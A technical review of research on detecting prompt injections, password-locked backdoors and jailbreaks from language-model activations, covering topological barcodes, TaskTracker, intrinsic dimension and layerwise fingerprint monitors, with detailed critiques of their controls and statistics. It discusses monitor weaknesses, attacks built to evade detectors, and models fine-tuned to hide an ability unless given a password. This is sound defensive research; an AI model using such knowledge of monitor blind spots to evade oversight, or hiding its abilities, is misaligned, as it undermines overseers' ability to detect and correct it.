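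The user's requests include coding challenges and question answering. The injected tasks come from existing safety and security benchmarks, including BeaverTails, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. These benchmarks contain many harmful requests, so a poisoned prompt often differs from a clean one by containing both an injection and harmful content. A difference in activations could reflect the topic of the injected text, the model's preparation to refuse it, or the prompt's additional length, rather than the injection itself.

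Two further groups of prompts would help separate these explanations. In one, the user would openly make the same harmful request, so the content is present without an injection. In the other, the data block would contain a harmless sentence of similar length. If the activations for an injection differ from those for both groups, the difference is more likely to come from the conflict between the user's request and the injected task.

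### From one prompt to a barcode

The local analysis covers Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi3-mini. For each model, Fay and colleagues sampled 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned prompts and took the last token's hidden state at every layer. They paired the hidden states of consecutive layers, making one plot for each prompt and layer pair, and later did the same for layers that were 3 or 10 apart.

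They computed barcodes for three versions of each plot:

- **Raw.** The activations as the model produced them.
- **Standardised.** Each hidden state rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 across its units.
- **Permuted.** The standardised activations with shuffled unit indices.

Each prompt gets its own barcode, so in principle the method could assess a single new prompt. But the reported results are averages over 1,000 prompts, and averages can differ clearly even if clean and adversarial prompts overlap so much that a single prompt is hard to classify.

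The computation is heavy for such simple plots, because 4,096 points have about 8.4 million possible edges and 11.4 billion possible triangles. Fay and colleagues describe an alternative in their appendix, the alpha complex, which only considers points whose surrounding regions touch. In a plane, it needs fewer than 8,200 triangles for the same points. The births and deaths would differ slightly, but the lighter computation would make it practical to shuffle each prompt's units many times and to run additional controls.

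### Results in three models

The main statistic is the average total 1-bar persistence of clean prompts divided by that of poisoned prompts. A value above 1 means that clean plots have more loops or longer-lasting ones overall.

In Mistral 7B, this ratio starts above 1, falls steadily with depth and drops below 1 near layer 12. In Llama 3 8B, it also falls, crossing 1 around layer 15 or later. In Phi3-mini, it mostly falls or follows a shallow curve but never crosses 1, so clean prompts have the higher total persistence at every depth. The mean death of 0-bars behaves similarly in the last two models, with a crossing in Llama 3 but none in Phi3-mini.

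Fay and colleagues interpret the Mistral result as a structural phase shift. In their account, clean prompts start with a complex structure that simplifies as the network refines its representation, while poisoned prompts start with a simpler structure that becomes more complex. They conclude that adversarial influence substantially reorganizes how the deeper layers process information.

The difference between clean and poisoned prompts is much smaller in the permuted plots than in the raw and standardised ones. In Phi3-mini, the ratio stays close to its baseline for the permuted plots but varies considerably around it for the standardised plots.

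This control makes it unlikely that outlier units cause the difference between the clean and poisoned plots. A few units can have far larger activations than the rest, which inflates the standard deviation used for standardising. Suppose one of 4,096 units is 50 times as large as a typical unit in clean prompts and 60 times as large in poisoned ones. After standardising, the other 4,095 units would be about 7% closer together in the poisoned plots, and total persistence would fall by about the same amount, even if nothing about those units had changed. Shuffling the indices would not remove this effect, yet the difference mostly disappears in the permuted plots.

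The difference between the standardised and permuted plots shrinks as the layers get further apart. In Mistral, the two plots give distinct ratios at intervals of 1 and 3 layers, but the ratios overlap substantially at an interval of 10. Fay and colleagues take this to mean that neighbouring layers operate on similar groups of neurons, and that the interactions which separate clean from poisoned prompts weaken with distance.

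### Whether the crossing reflects size or shape

Raw persistence depends on the size of the activations, because doubling every activation doubles all distances and therefore the length of every bar. If the hidden states of poisoned prompts are 10% larger than those of clean prompts at both layers but otherwise identical, their total persistence is also 10% higher.

Standardising removes the overall size of the activations and preserves their shape, so it should show how much of the result comes from size. According to the preprint, the differences between clean and poisoned prompts became smaller after standardising, and the trend with depth disappeared. The trend therefore most likely came from size, although Fay and colleagues took these results as confirmation that the differences reflect changes in shape and not just magnitude.

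The conference paper reports significant differences in both raw and standardised activations. This is compatible with the preprint, since clean and poisoned prompts can differ in shape at many layers without the ratio falling steadily or crossing 1. The difference in the standardised plots is probably real, but the crossing near layer 12 is weak evidence of a change in shape.

A small difference in activation size can also move the crossing by several layers. If the ratio fell in a straight line from 1.2 at the first of 31 pairs of layers to 0.8 at the last, it would cross 1 at the sixteenth pair. If the poisoned activations were then 5% larger throughout, it would cross shortly after the twelfth. The gap between Mistral's crossing near layer 12 and Llama's around layer 15 or later may therefore have little to do with when either model processes the injection.

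A simple check is to plot the average hidden-state norm at each layer for clean and poisoned prompts. If the ratio of the norms follows the same curve as the ratio of total persistence, the size of the hidden states explains the trend.

### How much Pearson's r would explain

The differences in the standardised plots need another explanation, and the obvious candidate is the linear correlation, r. The points in these plots cluster around the diagonal, where a unit has the same value at both layers. Their average squared distance from the diagonal is exactly 1 − r, so the typical distance is 0.22 at r = 0.95 and 0.32 at r = 0.90. A lower correlation gives a wider band of points, which leaves more room for loops.

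The size of this effect follows from a simple argument. In a cloud with many points, the number of short loops is roughly proportional to the number of points, and their typical length is proportional to the gap between neighbouring points. This gap grows with the square root of the area per point, so for a fixed number of points, total persistence grows with the square root of the cloud's area. If the activations at the two layers have a joint normal distribution, the area is proportional to √(1 − r²). Total 1-bar persistence is then roughly proportional to:

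(1 − r²)^(1/4)

| Pearson's r | Total 1-bar persistence, relative to r = 0 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.38 |

If r were 0.95 for clean prompts and 0.90 for poisoned ones, poisoned prompts would have about 18% more total persistence, even with no non-linear dependence. Real activations have heavier tails than a normal distribution, so the exact numbers would differ.

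A difference in r would also produce the other local results. Shuffling 4,096 units reduces r to about zero in every plot, typically within 0.02. This would tend to increase total persistence, because it turns a narrow band into a broad cloud, but it would also remove the difference between clean and poisoned prompts. The control therefore shows that the result depends on matching units, but it cannot distinguish a linear relation between them from a non-linear one.

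The fading contrast between distant layers is also consistent with this explanation. Correlation (r) normally falls as layers get further apart, and the same change in r affects total persistence less when r is lower. A drop from 0.95 to 0.90 raises total persistence by 18%, but one from 0.70 to 0.65 raises it by only 3%. The contrast could therefore fade even if the injection lowered r by the same amount at every interval.

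The agreement between 0-bars and 1-bars adds little support for a topological explanation. The total persistence of the 0-bars follows the same square-root rule, so both statistics rise when the cloud covers a larger area. And because every plot for a given model has the same number of points, the mean death of the 0-bars is just that total divided by a constant.

Neither version of the study compares the local method with Pearson's r or distance correlation. The preprint argues that direct comparisons with linear probes and other interpretability methods are neither feasible nor meaningful, because the methods capture different aspects of a model. That argument does not apply to r and distance correlation, which use the same 4,096 points as the barcode and require less computation.

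If r explains the difference, the finding has a simple interpretation. Across units, r is the cosine similarity between the two hidden states after subtracting each one's mean, so a lower r for poisoned prompts would mean that a layer changes the direction of the last token's hidden state more when the prompt contains an injection. That could be a useful observation about how injections affect a model, but explaining it would not require topology or any special role for individual units.

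A more selective shuffle could test for the non-linear part:

1. For one prompt and one pair of layers, fit a straight line that predicts each unit's later activation from its earlier one.
2. Shuffle the prediction errors among the units and add them back to the predictions.
3. Compute the barcode of this new plot, and repeat for all prompts.

The new plots have nearly the same r as the originals but no other relation between the layers. If the difference between clean and poisoned prompts stays the same, linear correlation is enough to explain it. If it shrinks, the original plots contain additional structure. For example, units with large activations may receive especially large updates when an injection is present. Outlier units would need separate treatment, because the shuffle could give their large errors to ordinary units.

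One could also apply the same random rotation to the hidden states at both layers. The rotation preserves cosine similarity but makes the coordinates close to normally distributed, so the shape of each plot depends almost entirely on r. A difference that survives the rotation cannot depend on the original units. Fay and colleagues present their framework as independent of coordinates, which is true of their clouds of prompts but not of the local plots.

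### Finding informative layers without labels

In practice, nobody knows in advance which prompts contain an injection. Fay and colleagues therefore tested whether they could find the most informative layers without labels. They pooled the clean and poisoned prompts and computed the variance of each barcode statistic at every pair of consecutive layers. They then compared this variance with the absolute difference between the clean and poisoned averages. The table gives Spearman's correlation between the variance and the difference across depth.

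| Statistic | Mistral 7B | Phi3-mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total 0-bar persistence | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Total 1-bar persistence | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Mean birth of 1-bars | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Mean death of 1-bars | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.93 |

All of these are significant at the 1% level except the 0.35 for Phi3-mini. For total 1-bar persistence, four of the five layer pairs with the highest variance were also among the five with the largest difference, in all three models. With 31 pairs, the expected overlap by chance is less than one pair. The pair with the highest variance also had the largest difference in Phi3-mini and Llama 3, but not in Mistral.

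Part of this relation is built into the calculation. When half the prompts are poisoned, the overall variance is:

average variance within the two groups + (difference between their means)² / 4

A larger difference between the groups therefore increases the overall variance. For example, if the variance within each group is 1 and the means differ by 2, the overall variance is 2, and half of it comes from the difference. If only 1% of the prompts are poisoned, the factor of 1/4 becomes 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, and the overall variance is only 1.04. The informative layers are thus much easier to find with an equal mix of clean and poisoned prompts than in a system that rarely receives an injection.

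The size of the activations may also contribute to the correlation. If the raw activations grow with depth, the variance and the absolute difference both tend to grow, which gives them a high Spearman correlation even if nothing else links them. The significance tests compare the results with random permutations. If the permutations treat layers as interchangeable, the tests overstate the evidence, because neighbouring layers usually have similar values and the 31 pairs of layers are therefore not independent observations.

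A fairer test would compute the variance from clean prompts alone and divide the difference between the groups by the within-group standard deviation. If high-variance layers still separated the groups best, the method would be a practical way to choose which layers to monitor.

### The terms "phase shift" and "information flow"

"Phase shift" is too strong a description of the crossing at layer 12 in Mistral. In physics, a phase transition is a qualitative change in a system at a critical point, as when water freezes. The ratio in Mistral declines steadily, and the averages for clean and poisoned prompts happen to be equal at layer 12, which does not require an abrupt change in either group. The trend also disappears after standardising, and Phi3-mini has no crossing. Evidence of a phase shift would be a sudden change in the standardised plots at a particular depth, preferably at a similar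 relative depth in several models.

"Information flow" is also a misleading name for these plots, because the method does not estimate how much information one layer contains about another. A loop in a plot is a ring of units with certain pairs of activations, not a circuit in which one unit influences the next, and neighboring units in the ring may have no connection in the model. Fay and colleagues acknowledge that they do not interpret the loops.

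The permuted control shows only that pairing a unit with itself gives a different result from pairing it with a random other unit, which does not confirm their claim of a reliance on specific neuron-to-neuron pathways. The residual addition produces this difference in any transformer. Shuffling the indices would change the plot even for a layer that added random numbers to every unit.

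## Comparing whole layers in clean and altered prompts

In their global analysis, Fay and colleagues treated each prompt's hidden state at a layer as a point and compared the cloud of points from clean prompts with the cloud from poisoned ones. They again used the TaskTracker prompts and persistent homology, but a loop here is a ring of prompts, not of units as in the unit-pair plots.

### From prompts to 41 numbers

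The global analysis covers six models, from the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi3-mini to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The full dataset was too large to compute a single barcode, so at each of five layers, Fay and colleagues drew 64 random subsamples of clean prompts and 64 of poisoned prompts, with 4,096 prompts in each subsample. They then computed one barcode per subsample.

Fay and colleagues then reduced each barcode to 41 statistics. Thirty-five are the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and three quartiles of five quantities: the deaths of the 0-bars, and the births, deaths, lifetimes and birth-to-death ratios of the 1-bars. The other six are the number of bars, the total persistence and the persistent entropy, each computed separately for 0-bars and 1-bars. The team dropped statistics that correlated strongly with others, which left between four and nine per layer in Mistral.

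A logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, was trained on 70% of the subsamples. It labeled the rest as clean or poisoned without error in every model and at every layer tested. In Mistral, the mean death of the 0-bars and the number of 1-bars influenced its decisions most.

### The meaning of "topological compression"

Fay and colleagues call the difference between the two clouds topological compression. Poisoned prompts lie further apart than clean ones, even though the term suggests a tighter cluster. The mean death of the 0-bars, which equals the average link length in the shortest network connecting all the points, is higher for poisoned prompts in all six models. The compression is in the number of loops. A poisoned cloud usually has fewer loops, and they appear at larger distances and last longer. At layer 32 of Llama 3 8B, a clean subsample has about 192 more loops than a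 poisoned one on average.

The size of the hidden states could explain part of this pattern, as in the unit-pair analysis. Larger activations would increase the birth and lifetime values of the loops but not their number, so the loop count is better evidence of a change in shape.

Persistent entropy doesn't depend on size either, but it may add little information beyond the number of loops. Clean subsamples usually have higher entropy, which Fay and colleagues attribute to more even lifetimes. But entropy also rises with the logarithm of the number of loops if the relative spread of lifetimes stays the same. In Mistral, clean subsamples have entropy 0.15 to 0.22 higher from layer 8 onwards. Having 16% to 25% more loops would be enough to produce this difference.

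Fay and colleagues also applied cosine distance, which ignores vector length, to the change in each prompt's hidden state relative to a baseline run. In the deeper layers, these changes typically pointed in more varied directions for poisoned prompts than for clean ones, so the greater spread of poisoned prompts is probably not due only to the size of the changes. In the middle layers of Llama 3 70B, however, the directions varied less for poisoned prompts.

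Greater spread could also arise because the injected tasks cover many topics, which makes the prompts more varied. The activations would then be more spread out even if the model treated the injections as ordinary text. One could test this explanation by inserting equally varied but harmless text into the clean prompts.

### Classifying groups is easier than classifying prompts

The perfect score is for groups of 4,096 prompts, and averaging over a group that large makes even a tiny difference easy to detect. Suppose the clean and poisoned averages of some statistic differ by 0.1 standard deviations. If the statistic is normally distributed, the best threshold classifies a single prompt correctly only 52% of the time. The mean of 4,096 independent prompts has a standard deviation 64 times smaller, so the same difference becomes 6.4 standard deviations and the accuracy rises to 99.9%.

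The real difference is larger than in this example. In a separate test on Mistral, Fay and colleagues got perfect classification at layers 16 and 32 with as few as 30 subsamples of 100 prompts each. But a difference of 0.64 standard deviations would be enough for 99.9% accuracy on groups of 100 prompts, and would give only 63% accuracy on single prompts.

Fay and colleagues' linear baselines classify single prompts. One of them, linear discriminant analysis, finds the weighted sum of units that best separates two classes, and it already reaches 0.995 at layer 1. The perfect score for persistent homology is on groups of prompts, so it is no evidence that persistent homology detects injections better than a linear method. Persistent homology could not label a single prompt this way, because it measures the shape of a set of points and each prompt is only one point.

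The test is also less independent than it seems, because the training and test subsamples share many prompts. The 64 subsamples of 4,096 prompts contain 262,144 prompts in total, but the dataset has only about 62,000, so each prompt appears in more than four subsamples on average. Dividing the prompts into training and test sets before drawing the subsamples would avoid this overlap. Holding out whole types of injection would be better still, because it would show whether the pattern extends to unfamiliar attacks.

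### Exceptions across models and layers

The table shows the clean average minus the poisoned average for three models. In each cell, the first number is the difference in the mean birth of loops and the second is the difference in the number of loops. Compression, as Fay and colleagues describe it, makes the first number negative and the second positive.

| Layer | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Phi3-mini |
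|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 / 4 | −0.0005 / 87 | 0.0011 / 4 |
| 8 | −0.03 / 119 | −0.06 / 80 | −0.45 / 59 |
| 16 | −0.24 / 155 | −0.32 / 18 | −1.78 / 49 |
| 24 | −0.57 / 154 | −0.99 / 80 | −6.20 / 117 |
| 32 | −14.7 / 166 | −18.3 / 192 | −1.01 / −136 |

At layer 1, clean and poisoned prompts differ very little in Mistral and Phi3-mini, with loops appearing slightly later in clean prompts. At layer 32 of Phi3-mini, poisoned prompts have 136 more loops than clean ones. There are exceptions in the larger models too. In Mixtral-8x7B, loops last longer in poisoned prompts up to layer 24 but not at layer 32. In Llama 3 70B, which type of prompt has more loops varies between layers without a clear trend.

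The choice of layers also limits the comparison. Layer 32 is the last layer of Llama 3 8B, but Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so the results cover only the first 40% of the larger model. The most consistent finding is that poisoned prompts are more spread out than clean ones. The loop count follows the expected pattern in most cases, but not reliably enough to call the whole pattern independent of architecture.

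### Models that hide an ability until given a password

Fay and colleagues also tested backdoors, using Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They generated 3,347 questions modelled on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge and fine-tuned each model on two versions of every question, one with a password in the prompt and a correct answer, and one with no password and a wrong answer. The resulting models are "locked" by default and "elicited" when the password is present. Fay and colleagues treated the locked state as the adversarial one and recorded the last token's hidden state on held-out questions.

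The next table shows the elicited average minus the locked average, in the same format as before.

| Layer | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.005 / 27 | −0.01 / 3 |
| 8 | −0.19 / 14 | −0.34 / 28 |
| 16 | 0.04 / 11 | −0.05 / 135 |
| 24 | 0.67 / −0.2 | −0.12 / 62 |
| 32 | 14.6 / 9 | −0.98 / 28 |

Llama 3 mostly follows the pattern of the injection experiments. In Mistral, the differences in births and deaths between the locked and elicited states change sign at layer 16. By layer 32, loops appear much earlier in the locked state than in the elicited state and have shorter lifetimes. The difference in the number of loops almost disappears at layer 24. A logistic regression still separates the two states perfectly, but this doesn't mean that they differ in the same way as clean and poisoned prompts.

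These results contradict Fay and colleagues' claim that one consistent signature persists across both kinds of attack. They fit the weaker claim that both attacks change the shape of the cloud. Extra text cannot fully explain the results. The extra text is in the poisoned prompts in one experiment and in the elicited prompts in the other. At layer 32, Mistral's loops appear later for the prompts with extra text in both experiments, but Llama's do so only for the injections.

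If the held-out questions belong to the set of 3,347, no subsample can contain 4,096 different questions, so the clouds must either be smaller than in the main analysis or contain repeated points.

### Executed, ignored and refused injections

Fay and colleagues sorted the poisoned prompts by whether the model executed the injected task, ignored it or refused it, and compared the local dispersion ratio of these groups at each layer.

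To compute the ratio, they took the change in a prompt's hidden state relative to the baseline run and found the 30 prompts with the most similar changes. Principal component analysis then gave the variance of these neighbours along successive perpendicular directions, starting with the largest variance, λ₁. The ratio is:

(λ₂ + λ₃ + …) / (λ₁ + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The ratio is high when the neighbours vary in many directions and low when a single direction dominates. For example, three variances of 3 give a ratio of 2, while variances of 6, 2 and 1 give a ratio of 0.5. Apart from the effect of ε, the ratio doesn't depend on the scale of the activations.

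Up to about layer 8, clean prompts generally have a higher ratio than injected ones. Around layer 16, the ratio for executed and ignored injections rises above that for clean prompts, while the ratio for refused injections falls below it. In Llama 3, refused injections also have a brief early peak. Fay and colleagues suggest that the model uses extra capacity to elaborate the injected instructions, and that a refusal stops this.

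But ignored injections show the same increase as executed ones, so a high ratio in the middle layers doesn't indicate that the model will carry out the injected task. It may only reflect that the prompt contains two tasks. The ratio may be low for refusals because they tend to begin with similar words. The last token's hidden state determines the first word of the answer, so these states may vary in fewer directions.

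Two details of the method weaken the evidence. Fay and colleagues chose 30 neighbours because that number gave the largest difference between clean and poisoned prompts, which exaggerates the difference unless one then measures it on new data. As a control, they also mixed clean and poisoned prompts and split the mixture randomly into two halves. The average ratios of the halves should differ only by chance, but Fay and colleagues report systematic differences and take them as support for the measure. Such differences would normally indicate a fault in the split or the calculation.

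### Attacks designed to evade detection

The LLMail-Inject dataset comes from a public competition in which participants tried to get injections past several defences, including TaskTracker. Fay and colleagues compared some of these attacks with 100 clean counterparts that they generated with a language model and checked by hand. They used only layer 16 of Mistral.

The attacks again had fewer loops, and these appeared at larger distances. The evidence that the attacks were more spread out was mixed, because their 0-bars had a higher median death but a lower mean. Fay and colleagues attribute the lower mean to a few attacks with very similar hidden states.

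This is weak support for a signature that survives deliberate evasion. The clean barcode has 64 0-bars and the attack barcode has 50, so the clouds apparently differ in their number of distinct points. A smaller cloud tends to have fewer loops. The texts also come from different sources, a language model and competition participants. Drawing many equally large subsamples from both groups, at several layers, would be more convincing.

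### Where clouds and unit pairs disagree

An injection can change the cloud of prompts without changing the plots of unit pairs, or the reverse. Suppose the injected tasks cover many topics, but each layer changes a poisoned hidden state about as much as a clean one. The poisoned cloud is then more spread out, while the unit-pair plots look the same. If a layer instead applies the same additional rotation to every poisoned hidden state, the distances between poisoned prompts don't change, so their cloud keeps its shape. But each unit's activation is now less similar to its value one layer earlier, which the unit-pair plots would show clearly.

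A cloud therefore shows how prompts differ from each other at one depth, which a plot of one prompt's units cannot show. It also doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, so one can compare clouds from models whose units have nothing in common. A unit-pair plot shows what happens to one prompt between two depths and doesn't need a large group of similar prompts.

Both methods can miss a uniform shift. If an injection moved every hidden state by the same vector, the cloud of states would keep its shape, but a linear classifier could easily detect the change.

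### Clouds of tokens within one prompt

One can also form a cloud from a single prompt by treating each of its tokens as a point. *TIPS* (2026) does this to identify ill-posed questions, using seven statistics from persistent homology at one layer. Unlike the global analysis, this describes each prompt separately.

The same change can affect clouds of tokens and clouds of prompts in opposite ways. The clearest example is intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions that a cloud occupies locally. A curved sheet of paper, for instance, has an intrinsic dimension of two. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) measured it for token clouds from 2,244 passages of 1,024 tokens each. It peaked in the early to middle layers, and shuffling the tokens raised the peak. But *Emergence of a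 High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024), which compares representations across many inputs, reports a much lower peak for random text.

Viswanathan and colleagues' explanation is that tokens in a coherent passage are related in meaning, which keeps their intrinsic dimension at around 10, and shuffling disrupts these relations. The last tokens of unrelated prompts have little meaning in common to begin with, and their dimension, typically around 40, mainly reflects the variety of the texts. The spread of Fay and colleagues' poisoned clouds therefore does not imply that the tokens within a poisoned prompt are also more spread out.

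Viswanathan and colleagues also used intrinsic dimension to detect malicious prompts. They computed it at each layer of Llama 3 8B and trained a logistic regression on the values. On three public datasets of prompts with 500 to 1,000 tokens, the regression classified 90% to 94% of individual prompts correctly. The safety classifiers Llama Guard and ShieldGemma scored between 52% and 80%.

The comparison favours the new method, because its logistic regression was trained on part of each dataset, while the safety classifiers were used without further training. In one dataset, the harmless examples came from a general text collection instead of real requests, so the method may have learned to recognise the source. It might also respond to any unusual text, since passages that the model predicts poorly tend to have a higher intrinsic dimension. Results for one dataset were also inconsistent across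 prompt lengths. Intrinsic dimension scored 92% on the longer prompts but 59% to 68% on the shorter ones, while a rival measure based on the model's uncertainty scored 65% on the longer prompts and 88% to 98% on the shorter ones.

### Six kinds of corrupted text

Corrupting a text gives more control over what changes than injecting an instruction does. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan and colleagues took 300 passages from Wikipedia and altered 5%, 30% or 50% of each in six ways. They replaced characters, tokens or words at random, simulated typing errors, replaced words with synonyms, and shuffled the tokens within one stretch of text. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models.

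They measured the effect on the output in two ways. Output divergence is the share of the generated text that needs editing to turn the answer to the clean passage into the answer to the corrupted one. The loss is the average negative log probability the model gives to each next token. The table shows the results for the smallest GPT-2 at 30% corruption.

| Corruption | Output divergence | Loss |
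|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.92 |
| Random characters | 0.883 | 7.21 |
| Typing errors | 0.796 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.577 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.569 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.421 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.387 | 6.02 |

Random tokens and random words change the output by almost the same amount, but the loss is 1.19 higher with random tokens, so the model gives the next token a probability about 3.3 times lower on average. Random characters change the output most but lead to a lower loss than random tokens.

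Some of these differences probably arise because the loss, by the printed formula, includes the model's predictions of the corrupted tokens themselves. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a token chosen at random has a loss of at least 10.8 on average. If 30% of the tokens are random and the others are as easy to predict as before, the overall loss is about 6.0. At least 2.1 of the 4.7-point increase therefore comes directly from the substitution. Random characters may instead lower the loss, because they break words into short fragments with fewer plausible alternatives. This could explain why the loss for random characters falls to 6.73 at 50% corruption while the output divergence keeps rising.

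### Similarity and intrinsic dimension by layer

Chan and colleagues compared the models' clean and corrupted hidden states using linear CKA and intrinsic dimension. They treated the hidden states as clouds of points, with one point per token. CKA matches the clean and corrupted clouds position by position and equals 1 if they have the same shape.

In GPT-2, CKA generally fell as the corruption increased. It was lowest for random characters and typing errors, and remained fairly high for shuffled tokens. Typing errors also change how the tokenizer divides the text, so their low CKA doesn't show that they disrupt the model most. If a misspelt word becomes three tokens instead of one, every later word moves two positions to the right, and the 50th clean token is compared with a token from earlier in the passage. Chan and colleagues cut all passages to 128 tokens, which makes the tables equally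 large but doesn't realign the words. Random words and synonyms can cause the same problem, whereas random tokens and shuffling keep the number of tokens fixed.

A useful control would be to add two harmless tokens at the start of a clean passage and compute CKA without correcting for the shift. Any fall in similarity would show how much misalignment contributes. One could also compare only the last token of each unchanged word.

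The small-sample bias of standard CKA may matter here too. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) confirmed this bias in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, using unrelated random data on which only a debiased version stayed near zero. Chan and colleagues kept 763 units of the smallest GPT-2. Even independent noise would score about 0.86 if they computed CKA separately for each 128-token passage, but the bias would be only about 0.02 if they pooled all 300 passages.

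Corruption can increase the bias in standard CKA. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that adding noise or breaking the match between examples raised standard CKA, but not debiased CKA, in the language models it studied. Random tokens could have a similar effect, since they spread the hidden states over more directions. Standard CKA would then underestimate how much the tokens disrupt the model.

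Intrinsic dimension avoids the alignment problem because it doesn't match individual tokens. Chan and colleagues estimated it from each point's distances to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and second-nearest neighbour, r₂:

d = N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

N is the number of points. In a high-dimensional cloud, a point's two nearest neighbours are at almost the same distance from it. If the second neighbour is typically about 10% further away than the first, ln(r₂/r₁) averages about 0.1 and the estimate is about 10 dimensions.

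In GPT-2, random tokens increased the intrinsic dimension most. At the higher corruption rates, random characters and typing errors reduced it in the early layers. CKA would show both the increase and the reduction only as a loss of similarity.

Internal changes and increases in loss also did not match across model families. At 30% random tokens, the GPT-2 models showed a larger change in intrinsic dimension than the Qwen2.5 models, but their loss rose by about 0.86 less. The two families use different tokenizers, however, so their per-token losses are not strictly comparable.

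### Adversarial and random substitutions at the same positions

In the closest comparison between adversarial and ordinary changes, Chan and colleagues replaced tokens at the same positions in both versions, choosing the new tokens to increase the model's loss in one and at random in the other.

At 30%, the adversarial tokens raised the loss of the smallest GPT-2 to 11.03, compared with 8.52 for the random tokens. Output divergence was 0.64 for the adversarial tokens and 0.57 for the random ones. Both measures were also higher for adversarial tokens in the other five models, at both 5% and 30%. The higher loss is unsurprising because the adversarial tokens were chosen to increase it.

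The internal results are more informative because Chan and colleagues did not select for them. In the smallest GPT-2 at 30%, adversarial tokens led to lower CKA and a larger increase in intrinsic dimension than random tokens. Misalignment cannot explain this difference because both versions keep every token in the same position.

It is unclear whether adversarial tokens cause a different kind of internal change or only a stronger one. Comparing them with random substitutions that produce the same loss could test this. Replacing 50% of tokens with random ones raises the loss to 10.24, so a somewhat higher rate would probably match the adversarial loss. If CKA and intrinsic dimension still differed at equal loss, the adversarial tokens would be changing the hidden states in a distinctive way. Even so, the result might not apply to prompt injections, which are not designed to make the next token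 hard to predict.

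## The depth at which adversarial inputs become visible

A monitor that reads a model's activations has to classify each prompt separately, ideally before the model answers. Several research groups therefore compute one number per layer for a single prompt and track how it changes across layers. The layer at which this number leaves its usual range can be taken as the depth at which an attack becomes visible. Published estimates of this depth range from the first layer to the last few, and they depend heavily on the measure used.

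### Detectors from 2024

*Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) introduced the TaskTracker defence and its dataset. TaskTracker records the last token's hidden state after the user's request alone and again after the request plus the retrieved text, then subtracts one from the other at the same layer. A linear classifier trained on the difference reached a ROC AUC above 0.99 on six models. (ROC AUC is the probability that a random poisoned prompt scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The classifier was trained without jailbreaks or malicious requests but still recognised injections made from them, which suggests that it had learned to detect added instructions and not just harmful topics.

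Kawasaki, Davis and Abbas (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Attacks With Residual Stream Activation Analysis*, averaged the activations over all tokens and trained a separate classifier for each layer. They repeated some tests on prompts of similar length, so that the classifiers could not rely on length alone. They also trained a classifier on the activations before the first layer, which shows how well prompts can be classified from their word choice alone. Both controls would improve many of the later studies.

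### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, developed a monitor that needs no examples of attacks. It learns what is normal from 200 clean prompts and flags anything that deviates too far:

1. Subtract the last token's hidden state at each layer from the one at the next layer. The difference, δ(l) = h(l+1) − h(l), is what the layer added.
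2. For each unit, subtract the mean of this difference over the clean prompts and divide by its standard deviation. The length of the resulting vector is the layer's score, s(l).
3. Convert s(l) to a z-score, which is its distance from the clean average in standard deviations.
4. Combine the z-scores of all layers into one number:

D = √( (z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄) )

Here z lists the prompt's z-scores, z̄ is their clean average, and P is the inverse of their covariance matrix. With 200 prompts and up to 48 layers, the ordinary covariance estimate is unreliable, so Min and colleagues use Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix. To set the threshold, they leave out each clean prompt in turn, refit the covariance on the other 199 and score the one left out. The threshold is the 90th percentile of these scores, so about 10% of clean prompts should exceed it.

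The second step gives small but unusual changes a large weight. A shift of 0.05 in a unit that normally varies by 0.01 counts as five standard deviations, while a shift of 1 in a unit that normally varies by 1 counts as one.

The last step accounts for how the layers' scores usually vary together. Suppose the scores of two neighbouring layers have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, D is about 2.1. If one is two above and the other two below, D is about 8.9, because that combination is very rare in clean prompts. D therefore depends on both the size of the deviations and whether they break the usual linear dependence between layers. It can also rise when a layer changes the hidden state less than usual, so a high D does not always mean a sudden jump.

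### Results by threat and model

The table shows the percentage of prompts that the monitor flagged. The backdoor row covers seven kinds of trigger and two target behaviours in each model.

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor triggers | 90.6 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Jailbreak: "do anything now" persona | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Jailbreak: optimised gibberish suffix | 65.5 | 84.5 | 99 | 99 |
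| Jailbreak: softer role-play | 62 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Injected text instruction | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Injected code, in an email | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Injected code, in a coding question | 43 | 88 | 91 | 100 |
| Harmful request without a jailbreak | 27 | 65 | 61 | 92 |
| Clean prompts in the jailbreak test | 13 | 16.5 | 17 | 22 |

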